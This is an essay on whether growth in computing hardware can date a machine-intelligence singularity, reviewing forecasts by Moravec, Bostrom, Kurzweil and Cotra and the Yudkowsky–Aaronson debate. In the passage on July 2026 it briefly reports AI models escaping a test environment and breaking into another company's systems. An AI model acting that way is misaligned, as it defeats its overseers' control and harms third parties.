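# Whether hardware growth determines when machine intelligence could reach a singularity

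## What a singularity is and what a date for it would need

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines surpass human intelligence and then drive further progress themselves, faster than people can follow or foresee. The word goes back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. People have attached dates to the idea since the 1960s, and many of those dates rely on the steady growth of computing power. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades and that, "based largely on this trend", he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after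 2030.

Whether a hardware curve can support a date like that depends, to begin with, on what event the date belongs to.

### The senses of the word

The British statistician I. J. Good called the event an "intelligence explosion". He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use. His argument includes no chip speeds or dates. He separately judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

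Vinge adopted Good's mechanism and stressed its consequences for prediction. Once minds greater than ours drive progress, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A forecaster might still say when that point will come, but not what lies past it. Vinge also listed more routes to that point than Good had: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought all but the biological route depend largely on better hardware.

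The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the word, argues from the historical record. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this outlook "accelerating change" and distinguished it from the views of Vinge and Good. Its core claim is that technological advances help produce further advances, so change speeds up. Its stronger claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, that forecasters can extend into the future. This sense of "singularity" is the easiest to date, and Kurzweil gave several dates.

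In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) instead sorted uses of the word by how strong a claim they make. Some people use it loosely for any technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable. A very strict use, close to the mathematical one, requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity. Chalmers's "core sense" falls between these and refers to an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. From here on, "singularity" has this core sense, with the added condition that the explosion ends far above human level.

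Chalmers supplied a rough scale for "far above". He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, though the term now covers any chatbot. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The scale assumes that the intelligence of different systems can be compared, which Chalmers granted someone might deny. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, object that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a stronger objection to measuring intelligence with a single number than to Good's argument, which requires only that machines keep getting better at designing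 machines.

Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the designers of computers themselves run on computers, so each faster chip speeds up their work and shortens the wait for the next chip. The designers need not become more intelligent. Either explosion could in principle happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. The distinction matters for dating a singularity because a curve of computing speed bears directly on how fast a given mind could run, but estimating how intelligent a machine could be also requires an assumption about how extra computing affects intelligence.

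### The declarations of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, several well-known people announced that the singularity had begun. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

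Objections came quickly, and most were about what "singularity" means. The psychologist Gary Marcus went back to Good's paper. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he takes the singularity to be a step beyond a machine that can do anything a human expert can, and calls the idea that AI has passed that point "laughable". Brian Jackson, a research director interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, wanted to see AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. He pointed out that the models in the Hugging Face break-in had been pursuing a task that people gave them. Shivam reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed the claim, because Altman had recently spoken of AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

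Others used a definition that made the claim easier to defend. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year (*Import AI 477*, 2026). Clark meant that AI had started to speed up science as a whole to a point where people struggle to keep up. As evidence, Clark cited AI contributions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment under AI control. Someone can accept all of this evidence and still agree with Marcus that Good's intelligence explosion is yet to come.

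So the same year can fall before the singularity or inside it, depending on whose definition is used. Even in Chalmers's core sense, a date could mark either the beginning or the end of the intelligence explosion. Altman's 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, described a "larval version" of AI improving itself, which could at most mark the beginning. Forecasts based on hardware usually concern when machine intelligence will reach a certain level, and the level that matters for the core sense is AI++.

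### Four quantities called hardware growth

Hardware progress, which Vinge wrote about as though it were one curve, includes at least four quantities that can grow at quite different rates.

One measure of hardware growth is transistor density, the number of switching elements that manufacturers fit on a given area of chip. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on an affordable chip doubles about every two years, is mainly about this measure. Another is price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Denser chips and better chip designs usually improve it, while a shortage that raises chip prices makes it worse.

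Recent discussion of AI more often concerns the compute in a single training run. Compute is the amount of computation, usually measured in arithmetic operations, and a training run is the process in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute grows with price-performance, but also with the developer's budget and the length of the run. Suppose a company spends twice as much on hardware as it did for its last model, gets 1.4 times as much speed per dollar, and trains for 1.5 times as long. The compute in the run rises by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 1.5, or 4.2. Better hardware accounts for only the factor of 1.4. The rest comes from spending more and training longer, which the company cannot keep doing indefinitely because budgets are limited and developers don't want to wait many years for a run to finish.

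The world's total stock of computing hardware determines how many AI systems can run at once and how many experiments researchers can try in parallel. This stock can grow even if chips don't improve, because factories can make more of them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that expands chip production. Improving software has the shortest delays because developers only need to train new models, while expanding production has the longest because it requires building factories.

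None of these four quantities registers an improvement in method. Algorithmic efficiency does: it is a measure of how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Multiplying physical compute by the gains in algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. Suppose last year's best method needed 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain test score, and this year's needs a quarter of that. Suppose also that this year's largest training run uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as last year's 10²⁵. Its effective compute, in last year's terms, is 4 × 3 × 10²⁵, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. That is a twelvefold rise, of which hardware and spending supplied a factor of three. Had the hardware stood still, effective compute would still have grown fourfold. (The multiplication assumes that the new method saves the same fraction at every scale, which need not be true.)

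A forecaster who extends "the hardware curve" therefore has to choose which of these quantities to project, and a growth rate that is right for one may be badly wrong for another.

### The inference from growth to a date

With the terms in place, the reasoning behind a hardware-based date comes to this:

1. Levels of intelligence far above the human level are possible.
2. Reaching a given level takes some quantity of resources.
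3. Those resources grow at a known rate.
4. Therefore the level arrives by a certain date.

If the resource is compute, which doubles every *d* years, and the level needs *R* times as much as exists today, the wait is *d* × log₂ *R* years. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, or about twenty years if compute doubles every two years. Much of the method's appeal comes from the logarithm, because at that rate a forecaster who underestimates the requirement tenfold is off by less than seven years.

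Knowing that AI++ is possible does not help with that calculation, because it does not determine *R* or *d*. *R* might be ten, or it might be more than anyone could assemble in a million years. Chalmers, for example, put time limits on the steps of his own argument for superintelligence, with human-level AI arriving "before long" and the higher levels "soon after". He stipulated that these phrases meant within centuries and within decades, respectively, and did not derive the limits from the possibility of the machines.

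The date therefore has to come from the other two premises, and the one about the resources required is the less secure. Vinge reported a 1992 workshop at which the participants could not agree how far computers were from the raw power of a human brain. A minority put the largest machines of the day within three orders of magnitude of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than most people believed, which could leave the machines as many as ten orders of magnitude short. At one doubling every two years, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes around 2012, and a gap of ten around 2058. Exponential growth reduces the effect of such disagreements on the date, but this one still shifts it by 46 years. These estimates also concern only matching one human brain. For levels above the human there is no brain to measure, so a forecaster needs a rule that gives the resources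 each level requires, which might be called a difficulty function.

The compute that a level of machine intelligence "takes" could mean the amount sufficient to produce it or only the amount necessary. If the compute is sufficient, the date it becomes available is the latest the level can arrive. If it is only necessary, that date is the earliest, and the level may come much later or never. Vinge leaned towards the second reading. He thought it probably foolish to expect human-equivalent machines before the hardware matched the brain, and expected the software to take longer, with "lots of false starts and experimentation". In 2010, Chalmers went further and called software the biggest bottleneck. In his view, extending hardware trends was not a good guide because researchers still had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. Algorithms have improved enormously since then,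 but his objection still applies, because a hardware curve gives a latest date only if someone shows that the compute is sufficient.

Whichever of the four quantities is used, its growth has to last until the requirement is met. Vinge himself described a future in which it does not. In that future, engineers fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, performance levels off, and the singularity never comes. The growth rate also has to stay independent of what the machines can do. If AI speeds up its own development, a projection based on earlier growth may put the date too late.

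That last possibility was still disputed in November 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* gives both sides. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI research suffers from diminishing returns, so faster progress will require exponentially more compute and money. On the other side, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in a report on Anthropic that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it observed from late 2025. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If that guess is roughly right, a forecaster who watched only training compute would have missed the change.

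## The view that hardware growth sets the date

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to believe that hardware determines when intelligent machines will arrive, though most of his field believed the opposite at the time. In the early 1970s he was programming a computer to see in stereo, and the mainframe was far too slow for the job. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, maintained that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were the problem, and he spent much of the next thirty years estimating when powerful enough ones would be available. He recounts those estimates, including the ones that failed, in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

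Moravec drew his best evidence from AI's disappointing early history. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) points out that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about one MIPS, or a million instructions per second. Computers became cheaper, but research budgets shrank about as fast, so laboratories went from million-dollar mainframes to ten-thousand-dollar workstations of much the same speed. After 1990 their computers doubled in speed every year, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess programs had kept improving throughout the lean decades, which fits the pattern because computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines.

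This is good evidence that slow computers had been holding AI back, but weaker evidence that fast ones are enough, because over the same years programmers were replacing hand-written rules with programs that learn from examples. Moravec attributed even that change to faster machines, since at around 100 MIPS a program has more adjustable parts than a programmer can set by hand.

### Estimating the brain and reading off the year

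To estimate a date, Moravec needed to know how much computing power would be enough. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 100 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the figure for the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

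His earlier estimates were lower. In the 1970s, he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10¹². For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he used the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³.

Moravec checked the 1998 figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had just beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to match Deep Blue's play, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so the check shows little more than that the estimate isn't absurd.

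The main alternative is to count the brain's parts and multiply by the calculations each one performs. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used both approaches in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). His lower figure was Moravec's 10¹⁴, which assumes that programmers can imitate a cluster of a thousand neurons without simulating every neuron in it. His upper figure assumes that every neuron is simulated. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and five bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second.

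Bostrom's range runs from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, a factor of 1,000. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ from there takes a 67-fold increase, or about 6.1 doublings, and reaching 10¹⁷ takes about ten more. Bostrom considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
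|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | start of 2004 | early 2007 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | start of 2014 | start of 2022 |

His published dates run slightly later in places: 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the upper.

The date depends on the logarithm of the computing power needed to match the brain, so a thousandfold disagreement about that power shifts the date by only ten years at the faster pace and fifteen at the slower. Kurzweil made the same point about his own estimate. Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2020 and thought it less than 10 per cent likely that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second. Even that very cautious figure is ten million times Moravec's, or about 23 doublings, which would delay the date by about 23 years at the faster pace and 35 at the slower.

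An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast more. If the doubling time were three years, Bostrom's upper date would move from 2014 or 2022 to 2046. He cautioned that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Moravec and Kurzweil were bolder and believed that the doubling time was shrinking, from two or three years in mid-century to about one year in the late 1990s.

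Moravec and Kurzweil also considered price. Moravec saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when people were much cheaper, so he looked for the year when a $1,000 machine would reach 10¹⁴. He estimated that this would happen in the 2020s. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he lowered the requirement to 10¹⁶ and moved the date to 2020. He expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

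Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from extending the same curve. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the steps. Kurzweil put the combined capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second and projected that $1,000 would buy that much by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it adds a billion times the capacity of the human race annually, a change Kurzweil thought profound enough to call the singularity. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion. On Kurzweil's own figures, the computing capacity produced each year would already equal that of all human brains in the early 2030s, which sounds disruptive enough. The 2045 date therefore depends on choosing a billion as the threshold, and nothing about hardware or brains leads to that number.

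### How soon software follows

These dates are for computer hardware, which Kurzweil conceded is "necessary but not sufficient", since the organization of its contents is also critical. The method therefore also assumes that software follows soon after. Chalmers, who called software the biggest bottleneck, would not have accepted this assumption, but the forecasters had reasons for it.

Kurzweil argued that engineers could copy the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions, and he expected working models of every region by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never quantified how fast understanding of the brain was growing or compared that growth with the growth of hardware. Data can also accumulate much faster than researchers' understanding of it.

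Bostrom also offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would learn enough about how brains work within fifteen years, by 2012. He argued that the wait could be this short because the cortex may run on a few general learning rules, in which case engineers would have to discover only those. Two findings suggest that the same cortical tissue can process sight, sound or touch, depending on its input. When researchers replaced the normal input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets with visual signals, the tissue became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can also use their visual cortex to read Braille.

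The most direct estimate of the lag appears in a blog comment. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia. He compared AI to cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys". A reader named William Newman replied that a baby's brain is probably no more complicated a design than the Unix operating system or the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, judging by the number of genes that control its layout. Newman wrote that such designs take several good ideas and a lot of fiddling, but that useful versions appeared only about a decade after the hardware they needed became affordable.

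Newman admitted exceptions, such as Vladimir Arnold's work on the stability of orbits, which came centuries after people could first have used it, but he thought them uncommon since the Industrial Revolution. He also proposed a test within AI, which was to ask how often someone has solved a problem such as face recognition with a program that would have run well on computers more than ten years older. If the answer is "rarely", software hasn't lagged hardware by much. Assuming Moravec was right about the brain, Newman expected affordable hardware within a decade and the design no more than a decade after that, which comes to about 2028.

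A short design can still be very hard to find, and the genes in question took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to evolve. The test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because programmers write for the computers they have. A program that needs this year's hardware doesn't prove that a less demanding one was impossible earlier.

The history of deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, supports Newman better than his own examples do. Dettmers (2015) observed that researchers in the 1990s had some sound ideas that were unworkable on the computers of the day, and that progress became rapid once they could use graphics processors (GPUs).

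### Biological anchors

Deep learning also showed that the brain comparisons had left out training. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but developers first have to train one, which takes far more. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. A computer running at Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to train it.

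Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the method around training in a 2020 report known as "Bio Anchors". She wanted a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knew how much compute training it would take, she used several biological quantities as anchors for a guess:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that one human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations.
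- The neural network anchors start from an artificial network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and apply what researchers know about how training costs grow with size. There are three versions, depending on whether the system has to act for seconds, for hours or for much longer before it can learn how well it did.
- The genome anchor replaces the brain-sized network with one that has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
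- The evolution anchor is all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since neurons first appeared, about 10⁴¹ operations.

The lowest and highest of these differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. Cotra gave each anchor a probability, with most of the weight on the neural networks, so her forecast was a probability distribution over dates. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She then compared that requirement with the compute developers could afford, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The median date at which developers could afford enough compute was about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

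In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged the report's premises impressively correct and its conclusion about twenty years too late. One likely reason is that the report allowed too little for better algorithms. To see how much such an error can matter, suppose the requirement is 10¹⁰ times today's compute, or about 33 doublings, and that cheaper chips and bigger budgets supply one doubling a year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the wait is about 24 years. If they halve it every year, the wait is about 17 years. The seven-year difference is about as large as the one a thousandfold error in the original requirement would make at the slower rate of algorithmic progress.

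### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected this approach in a 2021 essay written as a dialogue with Moravec, Cotra's employer and others. He argued that the date depends on how much compute is available and how much a mind requires, and that the requirement falls as researchers learn more about building minds. Human-level AI arrives when the available compute meets the requirement. Only the available compute can be graphed neatly, and a forecaster who has only that graph can't tell when the two will meet.

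Moravec and Cotra hoped biology would help them estimate how much computation machine intelligence needs. Yudkowsky responded with an analogy to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can deliver 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either one uses it.

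Yudkowsky added that AI methods keep changing. When Moravec published *Mind Children*, a typical AI program searched through possibilities and had no enormous training phase, so Moravec could hardly have included one in his estimate. Cotra corrected for this using the methods of 2020, but another change of method could make her correction obsolete. Researchers are always looking for methods that need less computation, so Yudkowsky expected the estimates to be too high. He also noted an old joke among forecasters, that strong AI is always thirty years away, and pointed out that 2050 was thirty years from 2020.

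One reply, which Yudkowsky imagined Moravec making, is that evolution produced the brain without foresight, so engineers with the same amount of computation should be able to do it too. Yudkowsky said that by this logic, existing supercomputers should already have matched the eyesight and agility of spiders. Another reply is that Cotra's model did allow for better algorithms. Yudkowsky thought a smooth halving of the computation required described improvements to the same technique, whereas the big reductions come from switching to a different one.

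Yudkowsky had more trouble with a third reply. If the method whose computing needs Cotra estimated would work at all, her figure is at least a rough upper limit on what AI will require, and therefore informative. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He had been calling the estimate both worthless and predictably too late, and those complaints are hard to reconcile. He ended up saying that the biological comparison reveals very little, and that he expected AI sooner for separate reasons.

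Yudkowsky doubted that the method would work, suspecting that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since continued to get much better systems from bigger training runs, which counts against this, although they have also added new kinds of training. He still looks right about the direction of Cotra's error.

### How the dates have fared

The forecasts include claims about both hardware and what machines would be able to do, and the two kinds of claim have so far differed in accuracy. By late 2026 AI outperforms most specialists at a good deal of mathematics and programming, but there is no agreement that it matches people in every area. Most of the capability forecasts are also for dates that have not yet arrived.

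| Forecast | Hardware | Result | Capability | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 in the 2020s | On course | Machines match people at everything by about 2048 | Not yet due |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers reach 10¹⁴ in 2004–08 and 10¹⁷ in 2015–24 | Right | Neuroscience supplies the principles by about 2012 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Supercomputers reach 10¹⁶ by about 2010; $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ by 2020 | First about right, second wrong | Human-level AI by the end of the 2020s; singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |
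| Newman, 2008 | Affordable brain-scale hardware by about 2018 | About right | Human-level AI by about 2028 | Not yet due |
| Cotra, 2020 | No single threshold | – | Transformative AI, median 2050 | Looks too late |

Bostrom's supercomputer dates have the best record. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, and Japan's Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Some of that growth came from higher spending, since Fugaku cost around a billion dollars, roughly ten times as much as the machines Bostrom started from. In 2000 he had proposed tracking how much computing power 100 million dollars would buy, and by that measure Fugaku was still a little short of his upper estimate.

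Kurzweil was also wrong about price. According to Carlsmith's review, a GPU that cost about $10,000 in 2020 performed up to 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought 10¹³, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had forecast for that year. Moravec's target was only ten times higher than that, and $1,000 would buy it by about 2028 even if computing power per dollar took two and a half years to double.

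In 2008 Bostrom explained that he had only been making the case for superintelligence by 2033, and he put its probability below 50 per cent. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by the end of the 2020s looks far more reasonable now than most experts would have thought in 2005, and so does Newman's forecast. Aaronson's estimate of centuries looks much too long.

If Kurzweil turns out to be right about the 2020s, it will be for different reasons than he gave. A $1,000 computer with the processing power of a human brain didn't arrive on time, and AI companies compensated by spending enormous sums on data centres. They also didn't develop their software by copying the brain region by region, as he had expected. Bostrom, too, expected the software to come from neuroscience. He specifically doubted backpropagation, a method of adjusting a neural network's connections to reduce its errors, because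 he thought it scaled badly. Developers use backpropagation to train today's models.

Moravec's mistake is odder because his own paper contains the correction. He thought nobody would spend millions of dollars of computing on one artificial mind, yet a few pages earlier he had described big computers "at the factory" that would learn from large training sets and pass the results to any number of cheaper machines. A developer that can copy a trained system can spread its cost over all the copies, so the price of a single brain-sized computer is no longer the obstacle. Moravec did not account for this when he estimated his date.

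All three were right about the broader claim that AI lacked computing power and that general learning methods would do far better with more of it. That claim explained the decades of slow progress and anticipated deep learning's success, but it doesn't supply a year. Kurzweil's 2045 in particular still depends on the price curve that was a thousandfold behind by 2020, and on a threshold of a billion times all human intelligence, which he never derived.

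## The view that the possibility of higher intelligence implies no date

Aaronson read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2008 and agreed with more of it than the title of his reply, *The Singularity Is Far*, suggests. He knew of no law of physics that forbids machines far more intelligent than people, and he thought they might well come if humanity survived long enough. But he didn't believe they would come by 2045, or even by 2300.

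The following year, Yudkowsky and Aaronson argued about this in a recorded video debate. Yudkowsky began by saying it seemed obvious that in the "not-too-distant future" someone would build an AI able to improve itself into a superintelligence. Aaronson answered that the only part he didn't find obvious was "not-too-distant". Yudkowsky meant 10 to 100 years, probably towards the lower end, while Aaronson guessed a few thousand years. Their estimates differed this much even though they agreed completely about what physics allows.

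### Why Aaronson expected a long wait

Aaronson works on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, and his field had made him wary of estimates. Complexity theorists can often state a problem precisely and know what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to find one. In that position, Aaronson usually looked for an easier question that someone would have to answer first. Human-level AI seemed to him to have a great many of these, nearly all unanswered. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but he thought even the greatest earlier mathematicians could have said little about how far away the proof was.

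That is a reason to give no estimate, and Aaronson had other grounds for his estimate of thousands of years. As a student he had programmed Cornell's robot football team, and he learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. He also knew the story that researchers in the 1960s had considered computer vision a summer project for an undergraduate. He thought AI researchers were competing with a billion years of evolution. He therefore wrote of a "million little keys", each opening a door with more locked doors behind it.

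If AI is like that, no single discovery can complete it. In the debate, Aaronson considered Yudkowsky's fable in which nine people in a basement do some mathematics that suddenly produces a superintelligence. He said that if superintelligence were to arrive that way, he had no intuition against its happening within twenty years. But most technology comes from large, visible efforts, and he expected to see ant-level AI and frog-level AI first. Yudkowsky thought AI was already past the ant level and moving toward the frog level, and Aaronson asked how one judges such things.

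The question was fair, and it applies equally to the figure of a million keys, since nobody had counted them. Developers have since used one general method, deep learning, to make progress in vision, language and mathematics, though it still needed a lot of adjustment in each area.

The economist Robin Hanson found a different gap in the argument. In *Aaronson on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he agreed that hand-coded AI looked very far off, but thought engineers would probably copy a whole human brain into software within half a century or so, which would not require them to find all the keys. If a shorter route like this exists, the difficulty of hand-coding AI doesn't imply a long wait for machine intelligence.

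### Ignorance of the distance

Yudkowsky's main reply, first made in the comments under Aaronson's post, was that people who don't know how to build AI will feel that it is very hard, and will mistake that feeling for knowledge that it is far away. Physicists know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, he said, so they also know that a clever shortcut is unlikely, but nobody understood intelligence well enough to say the same about AI. He added that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved.

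Aaronson disputed the second example. He said that physicists in the 1930s quickly saw what was feasible, and that Niels Bohr understood that building a bomb would mean turning a whole country into a uranium factory. In his view, they failed to foresee only that the United States would enter the war and do it. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, had just read a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard and reported that most physicists still thought chain reactions were impossible in 1939. The first reactor ran in December 1942, so if Vassar was right, most of the experts were wrong about something three years away.

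In the debate, Yudkowsky suggested that Aaronson's "a few thousand years" was hardly an estimate. He thought AI felt enormously difficult to Aaronson, who, when asked for a length of time, chose one that sounded equally impressive. Aaronson said that was "basically correct" and that he had given a number because Yudkowsky wanted one. He believed his "uncertainty is in the exponent", so the wait could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

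After that concession, the guess is not much evidence of a long wait. But Yudkowsky's argument also weakens his own estimate of decades, because anyone who can't tell that AI is far away would also have trouble telling that it is near. Aaronson should have asked where that estimate came from, a question he considered but dropped as "too glib".

Luke Muehlhauser began a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with this exchange. He thought it unreasonable to be 70 per cent confident that AI was less than 30 years away, and equally unreasonable to be 70 per cent confident that it was more than 100 years away. He argued that experts were unlikely to do better, because forecasters improve through feedback and the first human-level AI can arrive only once. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, had collected 95 predictions of AI's arrival and found that the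 experts contradicted one another.

### A date from the age of the field

Yudkowsky also tried to quantify "uncertainty in the exponent". A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before considering particular evidence. A logarithmic prior gives every tenfold range the same probability, so AI is as likely to take between 100 and 1,000 years in total as between 1,000 and 10,000. He said that anyone who starts from this prior and accounts for the time already spent should expect AI to take about as long again as it already has.

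The calculation depends on an assumption he didn't spell out, that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start of the field and success. Let *T* be the total number of years from start to success, and *t* the number that have passed. The logarithmic prior makes the probability density of *T* proportional to 1/*T*. Under the assumption, the probability density for finding the field at age *t* is also 1/*T*, for any *T* longer than *t*. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/*T*², so the probability that success takes more than *x* years in total is *t*/*x*, which is one half when *x* is twice *t*.

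Researchers usually date the start of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which made the field 53 years old in 2009. The rule therefore gives even odds of success by 2062. It also gives a 16 per cent chance of success within ten years and a 5 per cent chance that the wait will exceed a thousand years.

Aaronson objected that he couldn't literally hold a uniform prior over all exponents, because no such prior exists. Equal probabilities for infinitely many tenfold ranges can't add up to one. He had to limit the range, and his own words suggest the limits. If "hundreds" to "tens of thousands" means a remaining wait of between 100 and 100,000 years, with equal probability for each tenfold range, the midpoint is √(10² × 10⁵), or about 3,200 years, which matches his figure of a few thousand. He got that figure by leaving out every wait shorter than a century, which were the waits he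 and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

The 2062 date is fragile too, as a few changes to the assumptions show.

| Assumption | Date with even odds |
|---|---|
| The field starts in 1956; calculation made in 2009 | 2062 |
| The same, but made in 2026 | 2096 |
| The field starts with Pascal's calculating machine in the 1640s; made in 2009 | 2370s |
| The field starts in 1956, and research effort doubles every decade; made in 2009 | about 2019 |

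Vassar had mentioned Pascal as a possible founder of AI. The last row measures the field's age by the work researchers have done. If effort doubles every decade, they will do about as much work in the next ten years as they did in the previous 53. The second row illustrates Yudkowsky's own objection that the predicted date recedes as time passes without success. If AI took another fifty years, he said, someone using the rule two days before it arrived would still expect to wait a century. The rule considers only how long researchers have been working on AI and ignores everything else they have learned about it.

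### Moore's law without a date

None of these calculations uses computing power, though Yudkowsky had once relied on it. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 essay, which he later marked obsolete. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought Moore's law was useless for timing AI, because the timing depended on fundamental breakthroughs. In his debate with Aaronson, he called AI mostly a question of software, and Aaronson replied that Moore's law was "not a law at all" and had already stopped in some respects. Both men rejected hardware trends as a way to date AI but still disagreed about when it might arrive. Yudkowsky concluded that it could come within decades regardless of those trends, while Aaronson saw no reason in them to abandon his estimate of millennia.

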